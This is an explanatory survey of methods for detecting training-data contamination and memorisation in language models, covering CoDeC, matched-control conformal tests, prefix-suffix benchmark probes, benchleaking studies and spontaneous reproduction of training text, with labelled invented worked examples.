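
### CoDeC

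Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, score a whole dataset instead of a single text, and their method, CoDeC, needs no known non-members. For each item, the tester computes the average log-likelihood per token, puts another random item from the same dataset in front and computes it again:

```
change(x) = LL(x after another item) - LL(x alone)
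score     = items with change below 0 / all items
```

The researchers averaged the change over five random choices of the other item. They also ignored the first ten tokens of each text, where the switch from one item to the next has a strong effect.

Here is an invented example with two datasets of four items each:

| Item | LL alone | LL after another item | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | −2.10 | −1.80 | +0.30 |
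| A2 | −2.40 | −2.05 | +0.35 |
| A3 | −1.90 | −1.95 | −0.05 |
| A4 | −2.00 | −1.70 | +0.30 |
| B1 | −0.90 | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| B2 | −1.20 | −1.25 | −0.05 |
| B3 | −0.70 | −0.95 | −0.25 |
| B4 | −1.10 | −1.05 | +0.05 |

One of the four items in dataset A became less probable, so dataset A scores 25 per cent. Dataset B scores 75 per cent. Only the direction of the change matters, so A3's small fall counts as much as B3's large one. A real test needs more items, and Zawalski and colleagues got stable scores from about 100.

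The reasoning is that an item from an unfamiliar dataset shows the model the style, vocabulary and form of the next one. A model trained on the dataset already has this information, and the extra text can disturb a memorised sequence. In one example, a school maths problem from GSM8K, which the Pythia 1.4B model had never seen, became more probable after another GSM8K problem. A physics abstract from the model's training data became less probable after a similar abstract.

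Xie, Wang and colleagues found with ReCaLL that the likelihood of members changed little after other members, which may seem to conflict with CoDeC's result. A plausible explanation is that CoDeC counts even small falls in likelihood if they are consistent. CoDeC also leaves out the first tokens, where Xie, Wang and colleagues found the largest changes.

### The evidence for CoDeC

Zawalski and colleagues tested 13 models with public training data, from 410 million to 56 billion parameters. They compared datasets from each model's training data with datasets published later. The AUC here measures how well a method ranks whole training datasets above unseen ones:

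| Method | AUC, per cent |
|---|---|
| CoDeC | 99.9 |
| Log-likelihood adjusted for how well the text compresses | 89.6 |
| Min-K%, based on the least probable tokens | 78.5 |
| Log-likelihood alone | 75.7 |

The result is impressive, but the training and unseen datasets were not matched. For models trained on the Pile, the training datasets included Wikipedia, GitHub and arXiv, while the unseen ones included recent benchmarks, three newly digitised books, a log file from a researcher's computer and an internal Slack log. The test shows that CoDeC can distinguish familiar kinds of text from unfamiliar ones, but not that it can distinguish the training part of a source from a held-out part.

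*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) made that comparison with four Pythia models. On web text from the Pile, CoDeC scored 86 to 88 per cent for the training part and 84 to 86 per cent for the held-out part. On the proceedings of the European Parliament, it scored 92 to 97 per cent for the training part and 96 to 98 per cent for the held-out part. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80 per cent as a strong sign of contamination, so both held-out parts would count as contaminated.

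OLMo 7B's training history fits this result. Zawalski and colleagues computed scores for copies of the model that its developers had published from different stages of training. An untrained model scored about 50 per cent on every dataset, because added text changed its predictions at random. After 1,000 training steps, the scores were low, because the model could already use the context but had memorised little. The scores of the training datasets rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, then stayed largely stable until training ended at 477,000 steps.

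Kim and colleagues, who also used OLMo 7B, put one full pass through its training data at just over 450,000 steps, so 10,000 steps are about 2 per cent of the training. If the data came in random order, the model had read only about 2 per cent of the tested items when the scores nearly reached their final values. This implies that most of the score reflects familiarity with a kind of text, and that memory of the individual items adds little.

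Fine-tuning gives more direct evidence that exposure raises the score. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia, GPT-Neo, OLMo and Qwen3 models on one of ten datasets at a time, and the score for that dataset always rose above 90 per cent. They also examined a small Pythia model's attention on three GSM8K problems before and after two passes of fine-tuning on GSM8K. At first the model attended somewhat to the earlier problems in the prompt, but after fine-tuning it almost completely ignored them. Three problems are a small sample, but a model that ignores its context would gain little from examples.

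Here too, training on some data raised the scores of related data. After fine-tuning on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Pythia had high contamination scores even on MMLU questions it had not seen. Training on cropped or rephrased versions of a benchmark also raised the score for the original. This helps in checking whether a benchmark result is inflated, because a developer cannot hide contamination by rewording the questions. But it makes the score less useful for finding out whether a particular file was in the training data.

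CoDeC's results on Qwen 2.5 are more encouraging. The model's developers trained it on the training part of GSM8K and excluded questions that overlapped heavily with the test part. CoDeC gave 100 per cent for the training part and 27 per cent for the test part. Both parts contain the same kind of problem, so familiarity with such problems cannot alone explain the difference. This is hard to reconcile with the MMLU experiment, where training on some questions raised the score for others. How often the model saw the data could matter, but the paper does not test this.

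CoDeC normally uses one example, but in tests on ten datasets with Pythia 1.4B, adding more widened the gap between seen and unseen datasets. One likely reason is that several random examples are more likely than one to include something useful for the item under test. In an unseen dataset, that useful context raises the item's log-likelihood and lowers the CoDeC score.

### When CoDeC's score misleads

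Most unseen datasets scored below 20 per cent, but some reached 60 per cent. The highest scores were for Amazon reviews, news articles and a book of colonial memoirs. The Pile training set includes many books, and the web contains many news articles and product reviews, so the models had been trained on similar texts. A very diverse dataset can also score highly because one item reveals little about the next. A mixture of four unrelated sources, including maths problems and a meeting transcript, scored between 37 and 57 per cent, although each source alone scored below 20 per cent.

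Repetition within a dataset lowers its score. A dataset that consists of one text repeated many times always scores 0, whether or not the model trained on it, because the model can copy the answer from the added item. Choosing the most similar item as the added text lowered the scores of both seen and unseen datasets.

CoDeC could be a poor test for many tables, and Zawalski and colleagues did not try it on any. Every row of Iris has the same form and similar numbers, so a row in front would help a model predict the next one even if it had memorised the file. The rows are also so short that ignoring the first ten tokens would discard a large part of each, and a tester would have to group them into blocks. Zawalski and colleagues cut continuous texts into blocks of 600 characters, and the 150 rows of Iris would fill only about eight of these.

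Zawalski and colleagues recommend comparing several models on the same dataset, including one that cannot have seen it. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) does this for two maths benchmarks. Pythia 1.4B, whose training data predates both, had CoDeC scores of 14.9 per cent on MATH and 1.3 per cent on GSM8K. Qwen3 4B scored 45.9 and 28.2 per cent, and Falcon 3 3B scored 70.8 and 78.1 per cent. The researchers conclude that Qwen3 could solve much of the MATH test set by recall. That conclusion is too strong, because training on other maths problems would also raise the scores, and Zawalski and colleagues say that CoDeC is not yet suited to judging single items.

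They also made a version of GSM8K that redefines the arithmetic operations but keeps the word problems. All five models, including Falcon 3, scored 0.0 per cent on it, although they may have been trained on the same problems. If the tested texts included the new definitions, each text would have helped to predict the similar wording in the next, so a score of zero would not show whether the models had memorised the problems.

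Adding labels such as "Question:" lowered CoDeC scores even for training data, so Zawalski and colleagues advise scoring only the parts of an item that would have appeared in training. Low scores are also hard to interpret for large models. Llama-Nemotron Ultra, with 253 billion parameters, scored below 20 per cent on every benchmark. The researchers think large models rely less on memorisation, but CoDeC may just be less sensitive to memorisation in them.

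### Fifty thousand passages with a document in front

ReCaLL and CoDeC measure changes in likelihood, which may not affect whether anyone could extract a text. Satvaty and colleagues measured the effect on extraction directly by putting documents in front of 50,000 web passages. They used three chat models, versions of Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Falcon with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and prefixes of 32, 64 or 128 tokens. For each passage, a search program picked the most and the least similar document from a collection of Stack Exchange posts, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles.

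The table shows how many passages had a log-likelihood above the threshold of −16, first with the prefix alone and then with the similar document in front. The last two columns follow from the totals and the overlaps between the two sets that the researchers report:

| Model | Prefix | Extractable alone | Extractable after document | No longer extractable | Newly extractable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
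| Llama 3 | 32 tokens | 116 | 95 | 28 | 7 |
| Llama 3 | 128 tokens | 659 | 672 | 24 | 37 |
| OLMo 2 | 32 tokens | 87 | 74 | 22 | 9 |
| OLMo 2 | 128 tokens | 582 | 592 | 22 | 32 |
| Falcon | 32 tokens | 44 | 44 | 7 | 7 |
| Falcon | 128 tokens | 571 | 567 | 16 | 12 |

A larger share of passages stayed extractable when the prefix was longer. For Llama 3, the share was 88 of 116 with a 32-token prefix and 635 of 659 with a 128-token prefix.

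Satvaty and colleagues conclude that added text hides more passages than it exposes, but this is true only of the shorter prefixes. With 32-token prefixes, the similar document hid 57 passages across the three models and exposed 23. With 64 tokens it hid 72 and exposed 61, and with 128 tokens it hid 62 and exposed 81. An unrelated document hid and exposed about the same number at 128 tokens. A test with prefixes alone therefore misses some passages that a model can reproduce with added text.

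Some of the changes were very large. Given 32 tokens from the opening of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", Llama 3 assigned the next lines a log-likelihood of −21.2. When a document that included a question about a word for someone who loves silence came first, the log-likelihood rose to −8.8, an increase in probability from about one in 1.7 billion to one in 6,700. Llama 3 had very probably memorised the poem already, and the document made it easier to retrieve. The log-likelihood of some stock text from an online business directory fell from −2.9 to −49.6 when a question about statistical plots came before it.

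Added text can therefore raise or lower a probe's result without changing what the model has memorised, and it affects results from short prefixes the most.

### Why examples can weaken recall and also elicit it

In the row-by-row tests, examples helped chat models to continue a file instead of commenting on it. ReCaLL and CoDeC are based on the finding that added text can make memorised data less probable. Both effects are possible because a completion test depends on whether the model attempts the task and whether it recalls the answer. The studies did not test this explanation together, and the following numbers are invented to illustrate it.

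In the earlier illustration, two examples raised the probability that a chat model continues the file from 0.10 to 0.92, and a model that continued a memorised table was right with probability 0.60. Suppose now that the examples also disturb recall and lower that 0.60 to 0.50. A base model continues the file in any case:

| Model and prompt | Continues the file | Right if it continues | Right overall |
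|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, no examples | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Chat model, two examples | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Base model, no examples | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Base model, two examples | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The same examples raise the chat model's score and lower the base model's. For the chat model, the gain from attempting the task is much larger than the loss of recall.

ReCaLL and CoDeC mostly avoid the first factor, whether the model continues the file at all, because the tester supplies the text. If a chat model gives only a probability of 0.10 to continuing the file, this lowers the total log-likelihood by at most about 2.3, since the natural logarithm of 0.10 is about −2.3. Over 100 tokens, that is 0.023 per token. The reduction falls mainly on the first few tokens of the row, because after reading them the model has strong evidence that the text is a data file. The same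 model would usually fail a completion test.

The results from chat models mostly fit this explanation. The base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B got very similar CoDeC scores, so instruction training had little effect on the measurement. GPT-OSS 20B was a clear exception. It scored above 99 per cent on every dataset because it kept giving probability to ending the text and switching to a chat-like reply. This lowered the likelihood of the actual text throughout, even when the added text was identical to the tested text, and CoDeC scores such a drop as contamination.

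The chat format can have a similar effect. When Satvaty and colleagues put the prefix in a user's message and scored the suffix as the assistant's reply, all three models appeared to have memorised much less, and the difference was larger than any caused by the added documents. In training, the suffix followed the prefix directly, with no marker for a new speaker. A tester who scores likelihoods should therefore use plain text rather than the chat format.

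If examples from the same table raise the likelihood of its rows in a few-shot probe, CoDeC's evidence suggests that the model was still learning something from them, which is more typical of unseen data. If they raise only the number of correct completions, they may just have got the model to attempt the task. Measuring both on the same rows would help to distinguish these cases. Where a base version of the model exists, a tester can also run it with and without the examples to estimate how much they reduce recall, although the two versions may not have retained the same memorised data.

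## Checking completion tests against text the model never saw

The same worked examples can raise one model's score on a memorisation probe and lower another's, so testers need to compare each score with a baseline from text the model cannot have memorised. The Enron test used a rule for guessing email addresses as such a baseline, and matched controls can serve as one for any kind of text. Cooper and colleagues used matched controls to build a statistical test that limits how often a tester wrongly claims memorisation.

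### Why success on training data is not enough

The prompt that Cooper and colleagues used to make a model repeat a passage worked as well on unseen text as on training data. If tested only on training data, it would look like a very successful extraction method.

A 2021 definition counted a text as extractable if any prompt made the model produce it. A request to repeat a sentence would meet this definition, so the researchers who proposed it used only short prompts. That restriction would rule out most few-shot prompts, including harmless ones that only show a chat model how to continue a file. Testers who use matched controls, which are similar texts the model never saw, don't have to ban any kind of prompt. If every prompt contains its own answer, the controls score as high as the suspected training texts, and the tester has no grounds for claiming memorisation.

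Text the model never saw can also pass the adversarial compression test, which looks for a prompt shorter than the text it produces. Cooper and colleagues ran the test on Llama 2 13B and found a 14-token prompt for a 17-token line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained, though that prompt contained several words of the remark. The original software often accepted prompts that then failed to produce the text, so the researchers had replaced its success criterion with a high average probability per token. Llama 2 may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but passing this test does not establish it.

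### From control scores to a p-value

The test works with any score that is higher when the model produces a text more easily, such as a log-likelihood or a ReCaLL ratio. The tester fixes the model, the prompt and the score, applies them to the suspected training text (the candidate) and to N controls, and calculates:

```
p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)
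```

The 1 in the numerator counts the candidate itself. If the model never saw the candidate, its score comes from the same pool as the control scores and is equally likely to take any rank among them. With 99 controls there are 100 ranks, so an unseen candidate has a 5 per cent chance of landing in the top five. A tester who claims memorisation only when p is at most 0.05 will therefore make a false claim about at most 5 per cent of unseen candidates. Cooper and colleagues call this a conformal test, after a family of statistical methods that rely on ranks.

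The same rule can be stated as a threshold. For a false-positive rate of 5 per cent and 99 controls, the candidate must score strictly above the fifth-highest control, because 0.05 × (99 + 1) = 5. With N controls, the lowest possible p is 1/(N + 1), so 99 controls cannot support a claim at a level stricter than 1 per cent.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability. If the candidate is a non-member, swapping its score with that of any control must leave the joint distribution of the scores unchanged. The scores don't have to follow any particular distribution.

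The 5 per cent false-positive rate applies to each candidate separately, so a tester who checks 200 unseen rows should expect about ten false claims. The tester also has to choose the prompt before looking at the scores, because trying several prompts and reporting the lowest p-value makes a false claim more likely.

### Five examples and 99 control rows

Suppose that a tester suspects a base model of having memorised a table of hospital patients from 2019. The candidate is one row, and its score is the log-likelihood of the last four values given the rest of the row. The controls are 99 rows from the hospital's table for 2026, which appeared after the model's training ended. The tester runs everything twice, first with no examples and then with five complete rows in front. All the numbers are invented:

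| Prompt | Candidate's score | Fifth-highest control score | Controls at or above the candidate | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | −9.0 | −9.6 | 2 | 3/100 = 0.03 |
| Five examples | −6.0 | −5.1 | 11 | 12/100 = 0.12 |

Without examples, the candidate scores above the threshold, so the tester can claim memorisation at the 5 per cent level. With five examples, the tester can no longer make that claim, even though the candidate's log-likelihood has risen by 3, which makes the true values about 20 times as probable. A tester without controls would probably conclude that the examples had helped the model remember the row.

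The controls improved as well, and several overtook the candidate, because having rows from the same table in the prompt makes any row of this kind easier to predict. The model's weights are the same in both runs, so the row is still memorised to the same degree, but the few-shot prompt makes the memorisation harder to detect.

The result from the prompt without examples is valid if the tester chose that prompt in advance. If the tester would have accepted a pass from either prompt, a simple correction is to halve the significance level for each to 2.5 per cent, which makes a p of 0.03 slightly too high to pass.

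With a chat model, examples can have the opposite effect. Suppose an exactly completed row scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Without examples, the model comments on every row instead of completing it, so the candidate and all the controls score 0, and p is 100/100. With two examples from an unrelated table, the model completes the candidate and one control, and p falls to 2/100. The examples have shown the model what to do without making the controls much easier to complete.

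### Short and long endings on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, all of them in the training data, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and had to continue exactly, under greedy decoding, for 10 or 50 more:

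| Length of the ending | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The floor is the rate at which the same test flags passages the model never saw. For 10-token endings, it is about a quarter of the rate for training passages, so an experiment without these controls would overstate memorisation considerably. Comparing the two rates cannot identify which matches are due to memory.

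The researchers then used the probability of each ending as the score and set the false-positive rate at about 0.1 per cent. A 10-token ending needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorised, while a 50-token ending needed about one in 112,000. The share of training passages above the threshold, minus the false-positive rate, was 1.06 per cent for short endings and 2.64 per cent for long ones. The short endings had produced ten times as many exact matches but gave less evidence of memorisation.

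Tables pose the same problem. In the Iris dataset, the species at the end of a row is short and predictable, while a whole row of measurements is long. If a test asks only for labels, a model will get many of them right even on rows it has never seen.

### Choosing controls and interpreting a failed test

When the candidate is a table row, a good matched control also has the same columns and number format. A later edition of the same survey is often the best source, and ACS Income would work as a control for Adult, though the data in the two tables were collected decades apart.

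Controls also need the same kind of prompt as the candidate. If the candidate's prompt contains five other rows of its table, each control's prompt should contain five other rows of the control table, chosen by the same rule. Otherwise the controls' scores are too low because their prompts lack the examples the candidate's prompt had.

Poor controls can bias the result in either direction. Artificial rows with random values are harder to predict than real ones, so the threshold ends up too low and ordinary rows pass. Controls that the model did see have the opposite effect. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 Wikipedia controls reused text from before 2024. Removing them raised the estimated memorisation rate from 0.44 to 3.06 per cent at the strictest level. A later edition of a hospital table could cause the same problem if it repeats some patient records from the earlier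 edition.

For some texts there is no good match. For example, there can be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle and no new passengers on the Titanic. In such cases, Cooper and colleagues suggest using looser controls, such as recent mystery stories, and saying so clearly. For the Titanic table, recently digitised passenger lists from other ships might work.

As with the row-by-row tests, a failure does not show that the model has no memory of the text, because the number of misses is unknown. All 5,000 candidate passages from Wikipedia were in the training data, yet fewer than 3 per cent of the 50-token endings passed at the 0.1 per cent level. In the hospital example, a p of 0.12 means only that this test with this prompt could not distinguish the row from unseen ones.

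### Showing part of a benchmark question

Many researchers check a benchmark for contamination by running the prefix-suffix test on its questions. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) measured how often this test gives the wrong result. He gave seven open models the first 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the words in each question of MATH-500, a public set of 500 maths problems. For comparison, he used 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions. All seven models predate the 2026 contest, but three may have seen some of the 2025 problems.

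These are the percentages of questions whose endings the models reproduced exactly:

| Share of the question shown | MATH-500, Qwen2.5 7B | AIME 2025 and 2026, all models | AIME 2026 only, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 80% | 25.4 | 8.6 | 6.2 |

When given 80 per cent of a problem's text, every model "recalled" at least one problem from a contest held after the model's release. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", and sometimes that is all the model has left to complete.

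The number of missing words made a large difference on MATH-500 too. Anand also used a looser criterion, which flags a continuation if it shares most of its words with the real ending in the same order. With 60 per cent of each question shown, it flagged 31.5 per cent of Qwen2.5 7B's continuations when at most eight words were missing, and 5.5 per cent when at least 25 were. For each model, between half and three-quarters of all flags came from the short endings.

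Stock phrases such as "Express your answer as a common fraction" accounted for only 21 per cent of these flags, less than the 30 per cent Anand had predicted before the experiment. He attributed a flag to stock phrasing if the continuation resembled the endings of other problems of similar length as closely as it resembled the ending of its own problem. More often, the first part of the problem determined the rest, for example when the last words repeated a quantity defined earlier. A row of a table can be predictable in the same way.

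AIME problems differ from those in MATH-500 in style and length, so subtracting 8.6 from 25.4 would not give a memorisation rate. Anand therefore also compared each model with models from other families on the same question, and counted a flag as specific to a model only if the others' continuations were mostly poor. Under this rule, 9.8, 11.4 and 12.0 per cent of MATH-500 remained flagged for Qwen2.5 7B at the three prefix lengths, compared with between 0.2 and 3.4 per cent for the five models outside the Qwen2.5 family. The method needs no unseen text, which is useful for old datasets, but it would miss a famous problem that most model families have memorised.

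The test can also miss contamination. DeepSeek built two of the tested models by training Qwen2.5-Math models further. An earlier study found that the 7B version of Qwen2.5-Math reproduced 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 exactly when given 60 per cent of each question, but the two DeepSeek models had almost no specific flags. They may have kept the benefit of the contamination while losing the ability to recite the questions, though Anand does not consider this proven. The further training may also have made the models less likely to continue plain text.

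Showing less of the question only partly solves the problem, because it also gives the model less to recall from. When the prefix shrank from 60 to 40 per cent of the question, Qwen2.5 7B's exact matches on MATH-500 fell by more than half. Anand recommends showing at most 60 per cent and leaving at least 15 words. He also treats a negative result as weak evidence.

*KMMMU* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,466 Korean exam questions with images and tested whether three chat models had memorised them. For each question longer than 150 tokens, the models received the image and the first 35 per cent of the text, and had to write the rest. In half of the trials, the prompt also gave the name and year of the exam. GPT-5 Mini refused in at least 94 per cent of cases for every type of exam, and Gemini 3 Pro refused in 79 to 100 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash attempted more questions, but another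 model gave its continuations average accuracy scores of 7 to 19 out of 100 and labelled many of them as invented.

Lee and colleagues find no strong evidence that memorisation drives the benchmark scores, but they acknowledge that the models may already have seen the questions. Refusals don't show what a model has memorised. Showing the models a few completed questions from a different exam might have produced more answers, as examples from other tables did for Bordt and colleagues. Testing the models on unseen exam questions would have shown whether 19 out of 100 is more than guessing can achieve.

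The researchers' filtering may also have removed memorised questions. They started with 68,214 questions and discarded every one that any of four models answered correctly, which would have included questions whose answers those models had memorised.

### Test questions that were not in the prompt

A few-shot prompt can reveal memorisation without giving the model any part of the tested item. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which uses "benchleaking" for test questions that end up in training data, applied this method to four recent base models and 20 benchmarks. The prompts contained a few solved questions and one unsolved question, as in an ordinary evaluation. Evaluation software normally cuts off the output after the answer, but the researchers let the models keep writing and searched the extra text for other questions from the same test.

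An item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any options or context, and the reference answer. For programming problems, the model had to reproduce the reference solution, not just a program that works. The researchers ignored differences in spacing and capital letters, and excluded all questions that were in the prompt.

The table gives the percentage of leaked items on four of the benchmarks, and each model's average score on all 20 before and after the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong:

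| Base model | HumanEval (code) | OpenBookQA (science) | GSM8K (maths) | GPQA (science) | Average score | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 85.4 | 80.1 | 34.6 | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 78.0 | 76.5 |

Baidu's ERNIE model solved a HumanEval problem and then wrote the next four in their original order, including a misspelling of "example" in the first. A model could not do this from general knowledge of programming. The worked examples probably helped it recognise the benchmark, much as the first rows of a CSV file help a model recognise a table.

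Even this strict rule can produce false positives. On WinoGrande, which consists of pairs of almost identical sentences, all four models appeared to leak between 12.6 and 14.4 per cent. A model that has one sentence of a pair in its prompt can sometimes write the other by changing a word or two, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* does not treat these matches as signs of a leak. Similar scores in every model suggest that a benchmark is predictable. On OpenBookQA, three models leaked nothing and ERNIE leaked 85 per cent, so predictability is not a plausible explanation for ERNIE's score.

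A low percentage is less informative, since a model may have memorised items that it does not write out. The strict rule can also miss leaked items that the model saw in a different form. ERNIE's measured leakage was 96.3 per cent on HumanEval but only 6.1 per cent on HumanEval+, which reuses the same problems, probably because HumanEval+ has its own reference solutions.

The adjusted scores put ERNIE last instead of first. The adjustment is deliberately harsh, because a model could have solved some of the leaked items without having seen them. ERNIE's HumanEval score drops from 100 to 3.7, but this is almost no evidence of how well it can program.

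### Whether completing a text is good evidence at all

Liu and colleagues removed sequences from a model's training data and retrained it, and the new model still completed about 40 per cent of them. This is the strongest argument against treating extraction as evidence of memorisation. The rate does not apply to ordinary unseen text, because the researchers had selected sequences that the original model could already complete. They searched the training data for a random sample of the sequences the retrained model still completed, and found near-copies of every one. Under stricter filters, the sequences it still completed were mostly easy patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case in which a model had creatively generated a long text that happened to match a real one.

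Cooper and colleagues reply that near-copies should count as training data. If a model completes a famous quotation after training on a slightly different version, it has memorised the quotation, and the example does not undermine extraction. Matched controls can account for easy patterns such as counting, since unseen counting sequences would score just as high. They also argue that the failure of one procedure is not evidence against a different procedure whose threshold comes from proper controls.

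The two groups agree on more than this exchange suggests. Liu and colleagues also report a large overlap between the texts a model can complete and those in its training data. They mainly criticise defining membership by shared token sequences, a definition they show is easy to evade.

The near-copy argument works less well for their second experiment. Liu and colleagues took recent texts that the models could not have seen, including a Google blog post about a quantum computing chip, and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. They randomly switched letters between capitals and lower case in some versions and replaced tokens with random ones in others. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete a text exactly from versions in which about half of the tokens were random. These versions are far too different from the text to count as near-copies under the limits that testers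 normally use, but they still contain its information.

A test with matched controls would probably flag the blog post as memorised, which would be correct in the ordinary sense of the word, but it would be wrong to conclude that the post itself was in the training data. Tables could lead to the same mistake, because a model may have learned the rows of a CSV file from a website that presents the same records as sentences. Passing the test is then good evidence that the model trained on the information, but not that it trained on that file.

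### What a model reproduces without being pushed

Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* to find out how much memorised text a user could ever see. Their control was a novel Brown published in 2025. They scored overlapping 50-token passages of both books, removed quotations of older text from the control, and used the highest remaining control score, rounded up, as the threshold. Overlapping passages are not exchangeable, so this threshold has no guaranteed false-positive rate.

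By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*. But the threshold was a probability of about 10⁻²¹. A user would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a passage at that level. At 1,000 attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, the share falls to 12.3 per cent. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose to call a text extractable only if its score passes the threshold and the model can reproduce it within a realistic number of attempts.

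Even then, the tester is supplying the book's own words as the prompt. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured how often models reproduce training text when nobody is trying to extract it. They tested three base models with public training data: Comma and DFM Decoder, with 7 billion parameters each, and OLMo 3 32B. Each setting produced 10,000 outputs per model and collection of training text, and a search program looked for every output in the full collection. The table gives the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text, as a range over the four combinations of model and collection:

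| Prompt | Outputs with a long match |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence from a source similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

The researchers removed any sentence in the first two groups that occurred in the training data. For OLMo 3, they discarded 826 of 2,000 everyday sentences, which shows how much ordinary language a large training collection contains.

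To compare the settings, Barmina and colleagues define a propensity score:

```
propensity = rate without extraction / (rate without extraction + rate under extraction)
```

A score of 0.5 means the model reproduces as much training text without an extraction attempt as with one. OLMo 3 had a long match in 41.4 per cent of outputs with no prompt and in 9.0 per cent when given the start of a training document, so its score is 41.4/(41.4 + 9.0), or 0.82. The scores for the everyday and similar sentences were between 0.04 and 0.22. The score does not measure how much text a model reproduces, so the researchers always report both rates with it.

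Most of the text the models produced without a prompt was harmless. The longest matches included software licences, code and standard newspaper notices, which occur many times in the training data, but some passages occurred only once. Without a prompt, 6.6 per cent of Comma's outputs contained a long match of this kind, compared with 5.1 per cent when it received the start of a document.

When the models received the start of a document, they produced its true next 50 tokens in only 1.0 to 2.2 per cent of outputs. Most of the long matches came from other documents, so scoring a completion test only against the expected ending would have missed them.

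The 50-token limit does not come from unseen text, and output is more likely to match some passage among trillions of tokens by chance than to match one particular ending. The everyday and similar sentences never matched the training data for more than 49 tokens, which suggests that chance matches of 50 tokens or more are rare in ordinary prose, though they could still occur in standard legal text or code. The study tested only base models, and none of its settings included worked examples. A chat model may reproduce more or less training text in normal use.

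Agents can also reveal more when prompted to state what they know than when working normally. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested whether Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from Moonshot AI, knew rules that existed only in the hidden grading tests of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computer tasks. While solving the tasks normally, the model stated such rules in 9 of 63 tasks. When the researchers wrote the start of its reasoning so that it would list its instructions, it stated them in 34 of 66. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, stated them in 1 of 63 tasks when working normally and 6 of 66 with the prewritten start.

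An automatic judge made these decisions, and the model may have guessed some of the rules. In one task, the model had to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, and it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Music textbooks give standard ranges for the four voices, so knowing them is weak evidence of a leak. Kimi K3's six cases show roughly how many rules a model can guess, so the later model's 34 are harder to explain without exposure to the tests.
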